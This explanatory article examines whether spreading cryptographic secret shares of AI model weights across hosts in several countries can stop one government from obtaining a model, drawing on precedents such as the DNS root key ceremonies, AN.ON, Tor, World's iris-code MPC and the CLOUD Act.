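# Spreading shares of AI model weights across countries, and the limits of the protection

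## What spreading weight shares across countries is for

Spreading weight shares across countries is a proposed way to prevent any single government from obtaining an advanced AI model. The company that owns the model uses cryptography to turn its weights into several pieces, each useless alone, and gives them to organisations in different countries. If a government orders the organisation in its country to hand over its piece, it cannot run the model with that piece alone. Whether this protects the model depends on how many other pieces the same government can get from the owner, from friendly governments or by theft.

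A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Together they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer, and whoever holds them all can run it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes the stored weights as "what amounts to a single computer file" and counts access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) makes the narrower claim that, in some cases, the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

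The US Defense Department and national security agencies have reportedly already used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But a government that buys a service gets it on the seller's terms. Anthropic asked to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026, after months of dispute, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A government that holds the weights doesn't have to negotiate uses with a seller. It can also remove the model's built-in refusals because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, many safeguards are in the weights themselves.

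A state with no frontier developer at home has a further motive, which is to possess a model that it can run under its own control. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) distinguishes this from depending on a service that a foreign company operates and can cut off. It also warns that weights are necessary for such control but not sufficient. For Kimi K3, a model with public weights, the developer Moonshot recommends clusters of sixty-four or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run. A rich state could meet that requirement much more easily than a small firm.

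### Secret sharing

Secret sharing makes the pieces useless on their own. Suppose one weight is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. The owner picks two numbers between 0 and 100 at random, say 58 and 90, and calculates the third number needed to bring the total to 37. That number is 91, because 58 + 90 + 91 = 239, and 239 − 202 = 37. Each of three hosts (the organisations that store the pieces) receives one of the three numbers, its share. If the first two hosts pool their shares, they still lack the third number, which could be anything from 0 to 100, and each possibility gives a different value for the weight. All 101 values remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not help because the two shares do not contain the answer.

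The owner repeats this for every weight, using new random numbers each time, so each host gets a file that is about as large as the model and looks like noise.

Cryptographers call this version additive sharing. It needs every share, so if one host's share is destroyed, the model is lost. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme needs only some of the shares. The owner draws a curve whose value at zero is the secret and whose shape is otherwise random, and gives each host one point on it. With the parabola 37 + 20x + 5x², again modulo 101, the points at x = 1 to 5 give five hosts the shares 62, 97, 41, 96 and 60. Any three points determine the parabola, and so the secret, 37. Two hosts learn nothing about the secret, because exactly one parabola passes through their two points for each of the 101 possible secrets. The number of shares needed is called the threshold, and a scheme that needs t of its n shares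 is called "t of n", here three of five.

Neither scheme guards against a host that tampers. If a host changes the 58 to 59, the sum comes out as 38, and the owner has no sign of the error without a separate check.

Secret sharing differs from cutting the file into slices because a share on its own doesn't help its holder rebuild the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a slicing proposal, "model splitting", in which each party holds a different part of the real weights. A party with a third of the weights can try to train the rest, and the researchers who proposed splitting went on to ask how much computing that would take.

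### What an owner can spread

The simplest arrangement is to split the stored weights into shares and keep them in different countries. While the shares are apart, no complete copy exists anywhere, provided the owner has deleted its own. To run the model, however, someone has to bring enough shares together and load the result into the memory of a set of chips in some country, which puts the whole model in one place. It may stay there a long time. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in chip memory, notes that developers serve models from rented chips and shared data centres, and that the weights stay unchanged across millions of requests. Splitting the stored file therefore suits a backup, or a model that its owner has withdrawn or not yet released, but does little to protect a model in daily use.

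The owner can instead encrypt the weights and share out only the key. A key is typically 32 bytes long, so its shares take up almost no storage and can be sent abroad almost instantly, while the encrypted file can be kept anywhere, even in the country whose government the owner fears. The file's secrecy then depends on the strength of the cipher, which is a weaker guarantee than the one above, but the main weakness is again the moment of use. Whoever rebuilds the key can keep it and use it to open any copy of that encrypted file, so hosts that agree to one use cannot revoke that access later.

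Special hardware reduces the exposure in both arrangements. An owner could require that the weights be rebuilt only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that blocks even the machine's operator from accessing its memory. *AI Security Priorities* questions the security of the present generation because even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

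Only the third arrangement avoids rebuilding the weights. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the hosts run the model on the shares themselves. To triple the 37 of the example, each host triples its own share, which gives 73, 68 and 71 modulo 101. These add up to 10 modulo 101, which is also the remainder when 3 × 37 = 111 is divided by 101. No host has seen the 37. Each host can also do additions on its own shares. But a neural network must also multiply shared numbers by other shared numbers, because everything it computes after the first step depends on the secret weights. These multiplications require the hosts to exchange messages repeatedly for every word of the answer. Over long distances the delays add up, and they are the main practical objection to MPC between continents.

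Spreading shares across countries protects possession of the weights, but it doesn't protect against an order to provide the service. Even with MPC, the model's answers come out unencrypted, so a government that can order the owner to serve it can use the model without obtaining any shares. With enough answers, it can also train an imitation.

### How a state gets a share, and how to count

A state can get a share in four ways. It can order the host to hand the share over. It can order the owner, who placed the shares and may be able to recall them, to retrieve it. It can get help from another state, which may enforce a request under a treaty or quietly pass on what it has. It can also take the share without any order, by breaking into the host's computers, tapping its lines or seizing the building.

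The first two are forms of compulsion, a binding legal demand that a host or owner hand something over or do something. Such a demand need not look like a search warrant. Ford (2016), in *Backdoors, Trusted Servers, and Deanonymization*, wrote about a network whose users' anonymity depended on nine server operators. He imagined a state threatening to block an operator's service, which would destroy much of its lawful business, unless the operator helped unmask some dissidents. He left open what the operator would do. An owner faces the same kind of pressure. In 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though it did not demand the company's weights. Harris and Cho report that one court blocked the designation and another upheld a separate form of it.

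A state's reach is the total number of shares it can obtain in all four ways, including by orders, through other states and by taking them. Spreading shares defeats compulsion only if every state's reach stays below the threshold. If one state's reach meets the threshold, the model can be lost, no matter how many other states have a reach of one or zero.

The example layout has five hosts, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Singapore, with a threshold of three and an American owner. If each state can reach only the host on its own soil, the highest reach is one and the layout holds, since a state could get one more share and still be unable to rebuild the model. If the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada act together, each has a reach of three and the protection fails, even without help from Switzerland or Singapore. The hosts are in the same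 places in both cases, so the result depends on an assumption about how the three governments behave towards each other, which is a matter of law and politics rather than mathematics.

A share's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. A host in Singapore may be the subsidiary of an American company, and the litigation over a US warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin concerned whether an order served in the United States reaches data abroad. If it does, the Singapore share counts as one that the United States can obtain.

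Raising the threshold would leave the three allies without enough shares, but each share added to it reduces by one the number the owner can lose. If all five shares were required, the allies would be two short. The loss of any one host to a fire, a bankruptcy or a hostile government would then destroy the model, whereas a threshold of three survives the loss of two hosts.

The owner is the larger difficulty. It will sometimes want its shares back, to run the model or to move it. If the hosts return them whenever the owner asks, a US order to the owner is enough to recover them, and the reach of the United States in the example layout rises from one to five. The same is true if the owner has kept a complete copy. To close this gap, the owner must give up the power to recall the shares, and the hosts must be entitled and willing to refuse a request they believe is forced. A company that accepts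 this can no longer use its most valuable asset without permission from hosts in other countries. That is a lot to ask of a commercial developer, but a scheme without this condition protects only against orders to the hosts.

### Earlier proposals

The idea is older than large language models. In January 2016 the cryptographer David Chaum presented PrivaTegrity, an anonymous messaging system with nine servers in nine countries (Wired, 2016). All nine administrators would have to cooperate to trace a user. Chaum wanted democracies as hosts, naming Switzerland, Canada and Iceland, and planned to require each server's administrator to publish a policy on cooperating with the police. Unlike a model owner, he meant the nine to open the system in grave cases, but both arrangements give the same protection against any one government.

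Ford observed that the principle was not new. He compared it to a safe with two keys held by two employees, which stops one thief but not two who conspire. He also asked who would pick the nine operators and who would pay them. Others doubted that spreading the servers across countries would help. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Chaum Has a Plan to End the Crypto War* expected it to lead mainly to a "gift to" or an "operation against" each country, meaning that access would come through another state's help or be taken without an order. Techdirt's *Pioneer In Internet Anonymity Hands FBI A Huge Gift* made the second point, saying that an agency would have to compromise just nine servers and that the US National Security Agency could surely do that. The article gives no evidence that the agency could, but it is right that nine servers would be enough, since an intelligence service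 can break into them without getting nine legal systems to agree.

Horcrux, a password manager that Li and Evans (2017) described a year later, keeps shares of a user's passwords on several servers. Its threat model includes a cloud company that complies with a subpoena or a national security letter, a US demand for records that needs no judge. Li and Evans write that users who worry about such demands "will want to choose the jurisdictions of their keystores accordingly". They tested Horcrux with two stores in the United States (Virginia and Oregon), one in Ireland and one in Singapore, and required all four shares. Fetching a password took 1.59 seconds on average, compared with 0.80 seconds with three stores in the United States. For simplicity, they used Amazon for all four stores, though they say a cautious user would not rely on a single provider. One order to Amazon might therefore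 have been enough to obtain every share, but the passwords would still have been encrypted under the user's master password.

The clearest statement of the idea comes from a June 2019 exchange on the Cryptography mailing list, which began when someone asked whether Shamir's scheme would remain secure against quantum computers. Baker (2019), in *Shamir's secret sharing*, answered that no amount of computation recovers the secret from too few shares. He added that he had long advocated the scheme for "storing portions of a database in N different countries", chosen to minimise attacks on the cloud providers by "rubber hose" (cryptographers' slang for beating a secret out of someone), warrant or possibly extradition. He was "kinda amazed" that nobody did this already, and guessed that it was hard to find providers other than Amazon and Microsoft in enough countries. Stanley (2019), in *Shamir's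 secret sharing*, replied that shares should also be spread over independent companies, not just legal systems, and that providers in more than twenty countries already offered the same open-source cloud software. He kept his own systems in Australia, Canada and Poland.

Baker's guess fits the record. Chaum's prototype was also going to run entirely in Amazon's cloud, where American subpoenas could reach it, until he could move the servers abroad.

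At least one vendor now markets the idea for model weights. The undated white paper for PRIVATE.ME's *Xguard* claims that with shares in several jurisdictions "one legal order cannot compel full disclosure", and that a subpoena in one jurisdiction yields one share. That is true only where each order reaches one host. The product's own sample code stores the three shares of a two-of-three scheme with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all American companies, so the United States might be able to compel all three to disclose their shares. The white paper concedes that the weights are unprotected in memory once someone has rebuilt them for use. It also suggests, for speed, keeping enough shares for a rebuild ready on the servers that run the model, which would undo the spreading by putting those shares back in one place.

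The proposal closest to the frontier is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It sketches a joint project of nine founding states to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that two thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. The newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method or a similar one. The stated aim is to guard against defection by the United States. The governments themselves would hold the parts, and no private owner could recall them.

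With nine founders, a two-thirds threshold requires six shares. Five of the founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Forethought picks them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. If those arrangements extended to the shares, the United States could obtain five and would need only one more, from Germany, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Half of the project's data centres would also be in the United States, where the weights would have to be in readable form whenever the model ran, unless the project computed on shares. Forethought proposes giving every founder a kill switch in case the data centres are seized, but concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this.

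## The DNS root key, AN.ON and World: trust already divided across borders

Most of the proposals above have never been tested by a court order or a closed border, but a few working systems have. These systems divide access to a key, knowledge of who is browsing, or a database of eye scans among people and organisations in several countries. In each case, the number of shares one state could obtain in practice differs from what the formal division suggests.

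### The root key of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a computer can check the answer it receives. These checks all depend on one key, the root key signing key. Anyone who could use it freely could make forged records look genuine. ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

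The key stays in one piece inside hardware security modules, which never connect to a network and, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), can destroy the key if they detect tampering. IANA instead divides the ability to switch these devices on. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven volunteers, the "crypto officers", to do this, and excludes anyone affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each of the two vaults has its own seven officers. Another seven volunteers hold recovery shares of the key that encrypts the backups. These are secret shares as described in the previous section, and opening a backup takes five of the seven.

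According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a crypto officer keeps only the key to a safe deposit box inside the vault, where the smart card that helps to start the device is stored. But recovery-share holders take their smart cards away, and every year they must send IANA evidence that they still have them.

Verisign's own keys do most of the day-to-day signing of the root zone, and the root key only certifies those keys. IANA normally uses the root key at four ceremonies a year. A month or two before each one, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA then calls more than three officers to the vault, in case a flight is late.

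The officers pass fingerprint and retina scanners, and nobody may enter or leave until the work is over, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). They open their boxes and take out the cards. Three cards go into the device one at a time, each with the PIN 11223344. IANA publishes this PIN in its policy, so the protection has to come from the boxes, the cameras and the witnesses. The device signs Verisign's file. The three officers must stay while the device is on, and then staff shut it down and lock the equipment away.

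A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, but signing takes up only a small part of that time. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) includes the logs from a day when the device signed for three calendar quarters instead of one, and the time stamps on the first and last logs are less than thirteen minutes apart.

### Many passports, one country

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the volunteers by country. One of the fourteen crypto officers is American, and the other thirteen come from twelve other countries, including Sweden, Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Brazil. Two of the seven recovery-share holders are American, and the others come from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. Counting by nationality, the United States has one officer at the eastern vault, where it would need three, and none at the western vault. It has two of the five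 recovery shares it would need. Even together with Australia and New Zealand, it would not reach any of these thresholds.

But both vaults are in the United States, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and the other in El Segundo, California. IANA's policy requires each vault to contain every component that starts its devices. All seven cards are therefore in the United States, in boxes that a locksmith can open, next to the device they unlock. In the example layout's terms, the United States has a reach of seven of seven at each vault. The five recovery shares abroad don't lower it, because a government with a working device doesn't need the backups.

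ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) required its operating affiliate, itself a Californian nonprofit, to keep "all primary operations and systems" in the United States and to have at least two dispersed sites there. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) explain that the roles are spread to reduce the risk of collusion between the people who hold them. Spreading them seems well suited to that, because an officer who wants to misuse the key must find two others to collude with, probably in other countries. ICANN doesn't present the volunteers as a defence against the American government.

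The pandemic showed how much the arrangement depends on the officers themselves. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, wrote for IANA at the end of March that some participants had withdrawn and that he was not highly confident of reaching the quorum. Waiting was not really possible, because without new signatures DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July, and ICANN expected failures around the world.

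ICANN's board approved a ranked list of options in April. The first was the normal ceremony in Culpeper, and the second was a ceremony with only US-based people. The second was feasible because three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, exactly the quorum. IANA's list has only two of that year's seven under the American country code, so the third must have been living there while listed under another country. An owner that counts hosts by nationality could likewise get the number living in a country wrong, and that number can change whenever someone moves abroad.

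ICANN chose a later fallback, a ceremony in El Segundo with staff from the Los Angeles area. This was possible because it had "expressly designed" the vaults for staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. The officers sealed their box keys in tamper-evident bags and sent them to ICANN employees. IANA had also considered drilling the boxes open, The Register reported, but nobody wanted to repeat the twenty hours of drilling that a jammed safe had needed two months earlier. On 23 April seven people gathered in the vault, as ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* had announced, while the officers watched by video link from Mauritius, Tanzania, Uruguay and elsewhere. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures rather than three, which reduced the risk of a missed ceremony but meant that a stolen Verisign key would be a danger for longer. Olaf Kolkman, one of the crypto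 officers, told TechTarget that ceremonies are normally quarterly to limit that danger to ninety days.

The officers had agreed to the plan and there is no sign that anyone misused the root key, but employees in one American city used it with no foreign officer in the room. Employees under a court order could follow the same procedure, using a drill instead of the posted keys if the officers refused. The count of reach should therefore include any emergency procedure that lets the owner's staff act alone, even one that is rarely used. ICANN also needed the goodwill of the US government, with which it was discussing special guidance in case the lockdown closed the building.

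Michaelson (2025), a serving officer, praised the staff in *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"* but asked ICANN for a formal review of placing a device outside the United States, and suggested Geneva or Singapore. His main reason was that a body serving the whole world should be seen to be independent. He also worried that American visa rules could keep officers out and make small staff-run quorums routine. Hawker (2025), in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, made a similar case for Singapore or Switzerland on a network operators' mailing list, and identified the contract as the obstacle. The review's four recommendations, which Heineman and Koch (2025) presented that July in *IANA Naming Function Review 2*, did not include a move.

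Moving one vault to another country would give the operators somewhere else to sign, but the United States could still use the device in the remaining vault. Because each vault can do everything alone, the move would also let a second government use the key. A 2008 diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, came closer to what a model owner needs. It would have divided the root key into fragments held by several "root key operators", with a minimum number of them needed to use it. If those operators had been in different countries, no single vault would have been enough to use the key.

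### AN.ON and the order to log one address

AN.ON, a German research project of the early 2000s, divided knowledge about its users, rather than a key, among several operators. Web traffic passed through a fixed chain of servers called mixes, each of which removed one layer of encryption. The operator of the first mix could see who the user was but not which site they wanted, while the operator of the last could see the site but not the user. An investigator needed the help of every operator in the chain to link the two, so the protection was supposed to hold as long as one of them was honest. Dresden University of Technology ran mixes, and the project's partners included the Independent Centre for Privacy Protection in Kiel, the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

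In the summer of 2003, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office obtained an order from the local court in Frankfurt requiring the AN.ON project to log accesses to one internet address. The operators complied while appealing the order. They added a logging function to the mix software without telling their users at first, but the source code was public and users found the change there.

The project argued that the law the police relied on covered connection records a provider already had, not creating new ones. The regional court in Frankfurt suspended the order. The police then came to Dresden with a search warrant and took the logged record. The regional court later held that both the logging order and the search were unlawful.

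The operators won in court, but only after the police had obtained the browsing record. The damage in such a case may be limited, since a court can forbid the record's use as evidence. But a government that wants a model's weights in order to run them has little reason to care whether they are admissible. Hosts that plan to hand over a share under protest and litigate later therefore offer much less protection than hosts that can refuse until an appeal is over.

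The cryptography worked throughout, but the operators were not as independent as assumed, because the police could get the cooperation they needed inside one country and from one project. JonDos, a company that later ran the service commercially under the name JonDonym, sold chains whose operators were in different countries. It told customers that surveillance of such a chain would require orders against all of its operators, and so the cooperation of several legal systems. This is reasonable as far as court orders go, though it is a seller's claim. Adding countries would not remove another weakness shown by the 2003 case, in which the logging reached the mixes through a change to software that the project itself wrote. If every host runs code from one developer, a state that can order the developer to alter the code may get all the shares without sending an order to any host. A model owner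 who supplies the software for secret sharing or MPC is in the same position as that developer, unless the hosts inspect each update and can reject it.

### Tor and the state as an adversary

Tor is a larger anonymity network in which volunteers run thousands of relays and each user's software picks a path through three of them. The software needs a trustworthy list of relays to choose from. A small group of servers, the directory authorities, votes on that list every hour, and users' software accepts it only if more than half of them have signed it. In 2014 there were nine authorities, in the United States and a handful of European countries, so a list needed five signatures.

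An attacker who controlled five of Tor's authorities could sign a false list and steer users towards its own relays. It could also switch the five off, and the network would stop working within a day or so, once the last valid list expired. Forging the list and shutting down the network therefore take the same number of authorities.

In January 2010 the Tor Project disclosed that intruders had broken into two of the seven directory authorities it then had. Four would have been enough to sign a list of relays. The project rebuilt the machines and replaced their keys.

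Then, on 19 December 2014, it warned that someone might try to seize directory authorities within days. It did not say who was behind the plan. No seizure followed, so we can't tell from this episode whether nine servers in several countries would have survived one. The threat was credible, though, because only six weeks earlier police forces from more than a dozen countries had worked together through Europol, the European police agency, to take down dozens of sites hidden behind Tor. Borders are much less of an obstacle to states that have agreed on a target and a date than to a state that has to ask for help after the fact.

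Johnson, Jansen and colleagues (2017) tried to model this sort of adversary in *Avoiding The Man on the Wire*. Someone who watches traffic enter and leave Tor can match the two by timing, without breaking any encryption. They therefore treated a country as an adversary that can watch the relays and network links within its reach, and asked how users could choose paths that no single country sees at both ends. They also modelled, separately, one global adversary with some independent chance of controlling each network organisation and each family of relays. They evaluated both models on a map of internet routing.

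The main proposal was to let users express trust as a probability distribution over where their adversaries are, and to choose paths accordingly. In the simulations, this helped users avoid exposure. Earlier methods that chose paths by location leaked information over many connections, because an observer who saw which relays a user kept avoiding could work out where the user was. The new method made users in different places choose more similar paths.

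For weights, the useful idea is the probability distribution. The count of reach used so far gives each state a whole number, as if everyone knew which allies would help. Suppose instead that the United States is sure of its own share in the example layout, has an even chance of getting each of the British and Canadian shares, and no chance of the other two. Its expected reach is two, below the threshold of three. If the two allies decide independently, it still gets all three shares with a probability of one in four. If both follow the same intelligence agreement and so decide alike, the probability is one in two, with the same expected reach. The owner should worry more about how closely the hosts' governments move together than about the average. (The probabilities are invented, and nobody has good data for real ones.)

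The traffic analysis also applies to an MPC system, because the links between its hosts cross other countries, whose agencies can record what passes. If the hosts encrypt their messages properly, the recordings don't contain usable shares. But an agency that later obtains the keys to those links may be able to read shares of intermediate results and, in some designs, the shares of the weights that the owner first sent out.

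### World's shared iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the closest precedent for live computation by hosts in different states. It gives a digital identity to people who let a device called the Orb photograph their eyes. To stop people from registering twice, the system has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. It turns the image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 bits that describes the texture of the iris. It then counts the positions at which two codes differ, which are relatively few when both codes come from the same eye.

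A database of such codes is an obvious target, because nobody can change their irises after a leak. In May 2024 World announced that it had split the codes into secret shares and deleted the old codes. It has since named hosts including Nethermind, a London software company; the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg in Germany; a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley; and KAIST, a South Korean university.

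*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol. Three hosts hold shares of every code, and any two could rebuild it. To compare two codes, the hosts multiply them position by position and add up the products. With a threshold of two, the random curve in Shamir's scheme is a straight line. When a host multiplies its point for one number by its point for another, it gets a point on the product of the two lines. That product is a parabola, so the three hosts' points are enough to determine it.

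Each host can therefore multiply all 12,800 pairs and add up the results by itself. The hosts only need to communicate about the total, and then exchange a few more messages to check whether it is under the limit for a match. A longer code means more arithmetic but not more messages.

That is why the system is fast. Bloemen and colleagues reported over 690,000 comparisons a second on a single processor core, and billions a second on a set of graphics processors. These speeds show that organisations that don't trust each other can compute on shares at scale. However, the machines in such a test are connected by fast data-centre links, so the results don't show how well the protocol would perform between machines separated by an ocean.

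The hosts' names also don't fully show who could get at the shares. If the three hosts are Berkeley, Nethermind and Erlangen, two of the shares would be in the United States and the United Kingdom, which is enough to meet the threshold. World's published code also relies on Amazon's cloud services. If the hosts rent their machines there, a single American company runs the hardware for all three, much as in Li and Evans's test of Horcrux. World could reply that its hosts are meant to protect users from a data thief or from World itself. A threshold of two may be enough for that, but it isn't enough for a model owner who fears two allied governments.

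World has argued that its divided codes are anonymous, which would put them outside European data protection law. But in December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, which leads oversight of the company in the European Union, ordered World to set up a lawful procedure for erasing users' data and to delete certain records collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed and asked the courts to settle whether its technique counts as anonymisation. The more general question of whether a share is personal data falls under the laws on localization.

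The regulator addressed its order to the organisation in charge, assuming that the organisation could make the hosts act, so it did not need to find and order each host separately. The order served the users, and it was to erase data rather than disclose it. But if an owner can tell every host to delete its share, the owner can perhaps also tell them to send the shares back, and a less friendly government could order the owner to do so.

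### From keys and iris codes to weights

The most obvious difference is size. The root key has a modulus of 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes, and an iris code takes up 1,600 bytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and so does every share of it, which is far too much for a volunteer to keep on a smart card. Size hardly matters for a model in storage if the owner encrypts it and divides only the key. Much of IANA's routine would then work unchanged, including the yearly proof that each holder still has the share. Recovery-share holders must also be able to reach a vault for an emergency ceremony that starts within about two or three days of the call, a delay that the owner of a withdrawn model could accept.

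The root key is used for only a few minutes every three months, and three strangers can be there to watch. A popular model answers requests around the clock, so nobody can assemble a quorum for each use. World's hosts do compute continuously, but the comparison they run is a single shallow calculation in which thousands of multiplications can run at once. A language model must pass each word of its answer through dozens of layers in order, because each layer needs the result of the one before. The trick with the parabola still helps within a layer, but it doesn't remove the exchanges between layers.

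Model weights also have no equivalent of a new key. If anyone loses track of a new root key while moving it between vaults, IANA's policy is to treat it as compromised and never use it. A key already in service can be replaced too, though slowly. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists January 2025 as the publication date for the next key and 11 October 2026 as the date it should start signing. A stolen copy of the old key is worth very little once the world has switched, whereas a stolen model keeps working and stays valuable until the thief can get a better one. Tor could recover from the 2010 break-in by issuing new keys. A model owner who discovers that one share has leaked can do something similar by giving all the hosts fresh shares and having them destroy the old ones, but only before the number of leaked shares reaches the threshold.

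An owner could already protect a withdrawn model with a sounder version of the root key's arrangement. It would store the encrypted weights in more than one country, divide the key among the five hosts of the example layout, and keep fewer than three shares in any one building. It would also have to do without the staff-only procedure that ICANN fell back on in 2020. If too many hosts were unable to act, the model would stay locked until enough of them could.

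## The Dublin e-mail warrant and the treaties on evidence abroad

Storing a share with a foreign host keeps it from a government only if that government's courts cannot order someone else to retrieve it. Congress removed this protection for online services under American jurisdiction in 2018, after a dispute of more than four years over one e-mail account.

### The warrant for Dublin

In December 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for everything in a Microsoft customer's account. They used the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on access to data held by online services. Microsoft found that the e-mails themselves were in its Dublin data centre and refused to fetch them. According to Justia's case summary, *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), a court held the company in contempt, but the appeals court reversed this because the law did not authorise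 warrants that operate abroad.

Nobody disputed that Microsoft's staff in the United States could copy the e-mails from Dublin without involving anyone in Ireland. The government argued that the disclosure would happen in the United States, where an employee would hand over the copy. Microsoft argued that it would be a search in Ireland, conducted remotely. The appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. Under that ruling, a suspect in Chicago could have put his e-mails beyond the warrant by claiming to live in Ireland when he signed up, because Microsoft chose a data centre according to the country a customer entered and did not check the answer.

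Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. The CLOUD Act of March 2018, now in the U.S. Code as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the country. The agents obtained a new warrant for the same e-mails. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the Supreme Court then declared the old dispute moot and vacated the appeals court's judgment, so providers can no longer rely on it. If an American cloud company keeps a share in its own data centre in Singapore, that share counts as one the United States can reach.

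The Act covers companies that offer communication, storage or computing to the public. A university that keeps one share for one owner may fall outside it. Even so, a grand jury can subpoena records from almost anyone under American jurisdiction, and courts applied the same idea of control to subpoenas long before 2018. In 1984 an appeals court upheld a $1.825 million fine against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, for its delay in producing records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law protected them.

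### Who controls a share

*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) examines the phrase "possession, custody, or control", which Congress left undefined. Possession and custody are fairly clear, and the arguments are mostly about control. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could get it in practice.

If the Singapore host is a subsidiary of an American cloud company, an American court would probably find control on either reading, because the parent can appoint and dismiss the people who run the subsidiary, and the parent's engineers may administer its servers. Control is harder to establish if the American company is the subsidiary and its foreign parent holds the share. Global Data Review (2019) explains that the subsidiary then has to produce the data only if they are within its own possession, custody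 or control. An American sales office that cannot log in to the parent's storage has a good argument that they are not.

When an independent contractor holds a share, the contract matters most. If a Swiss company stores a share for the American owner and must return it on request, the owner has a legal right to it, and therefore control. The owner has no such right if the contract allows a return only when, for example, two other hosts consent. A court that looks at practical ability might still ask whether the hosts usually consent. If they have done so every time, the clause will look like a formality.

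The owner is best off with an unrelated foreign host that has no business in the United States and no duty to return the share on demand. Nobody under US jurisdiction then controls the share, and prosecutors have to ask the host's government for it. But according to Global Data Review, a foreign provider without an American subsidiary can still come under US jurisdiction through "minimum contacts" with the country, which courts assess on the facts of each case. And if a Swiss host rents its servers from Amazon or Microsoft, the American company may control the data even if the host is outside US jurisdiction.

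The CLOUD Act's own procedure for challenging an order that conflicts with foreign law is open to a provider only if the customer is not American and the foreign state has a data agreement with the United States. An American model owner fails the first condition, so its hosts would have to rely on the courts' general respect for foreign law, which did not protect the Bank of Nova Scotia.

### Asking another government

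The older way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its powers. An American prosecutor who wants a share from an unrelated Swiss host sends a request to the US Justice Department, which forwards it to the Swiss justice ministry. Swiss officials check the request against the treaty and Swiss law, and a Swiss authority orders the host to hand over the data, which goes back by the same path. In 2013, a review panel reported to President Obama that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

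Several newer instruments are meant to shorten this. The table also covers those that are not yet in force.

| Instrument | Who can order or ask whom | Offences | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaties | One state asks another, whose own authorities then order the host | Vary by treaty; many require that the act be a crime in both states | Usually no fixed deadline | In use. The United States has general treaties with the United Kingdom, Canada and Switzerland, but only a drugs agreement with Singapore, which can also help case by case |
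| US–UK agreement | Authorities of either state send orders straight to providers in the other | Serious crime, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The date in the order | In force since October 2022 |
| US–Australia agreement | As above | As above | As above | In force since January 2024 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | A judge in a member state (or a prosecutor, for subscriber data) orders a provider that serves customers in the EU | Subscriber data: any crime. Contents: a maximum sentence of at least three years, or certain cyber, child abuse and terrorism offences | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | Applicable since 18 August 2026 |
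| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Authorities order a foreign provider to disclose subscriber data, or ask its government to enforce an order for subscriber or traffic data | Any crime with electronic evidence | Thirty days for a direct order; up to ninety for traffic data through the other government | Needs five ratifications; had two by early 2025 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | One state asks another | The convention's own cybercrimes, and others with a maximum sentence of at least four years | No fixed deadline for contents | Open for signature since October 2025; needs forty ratifications |

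The United States made its agreements with Britain and Australia under the CLOUD Act, which lets the executive branch conclude them with countries whose laws meet certain standards. The agreements lift legal bars that would stop a provider from answering a foreign order, but they don't give any court new jurisdiction. An American order to a British host has force only under American law, so a host with no American ties can decline it, and prosecutors then have to go back to mutual legal assistance.

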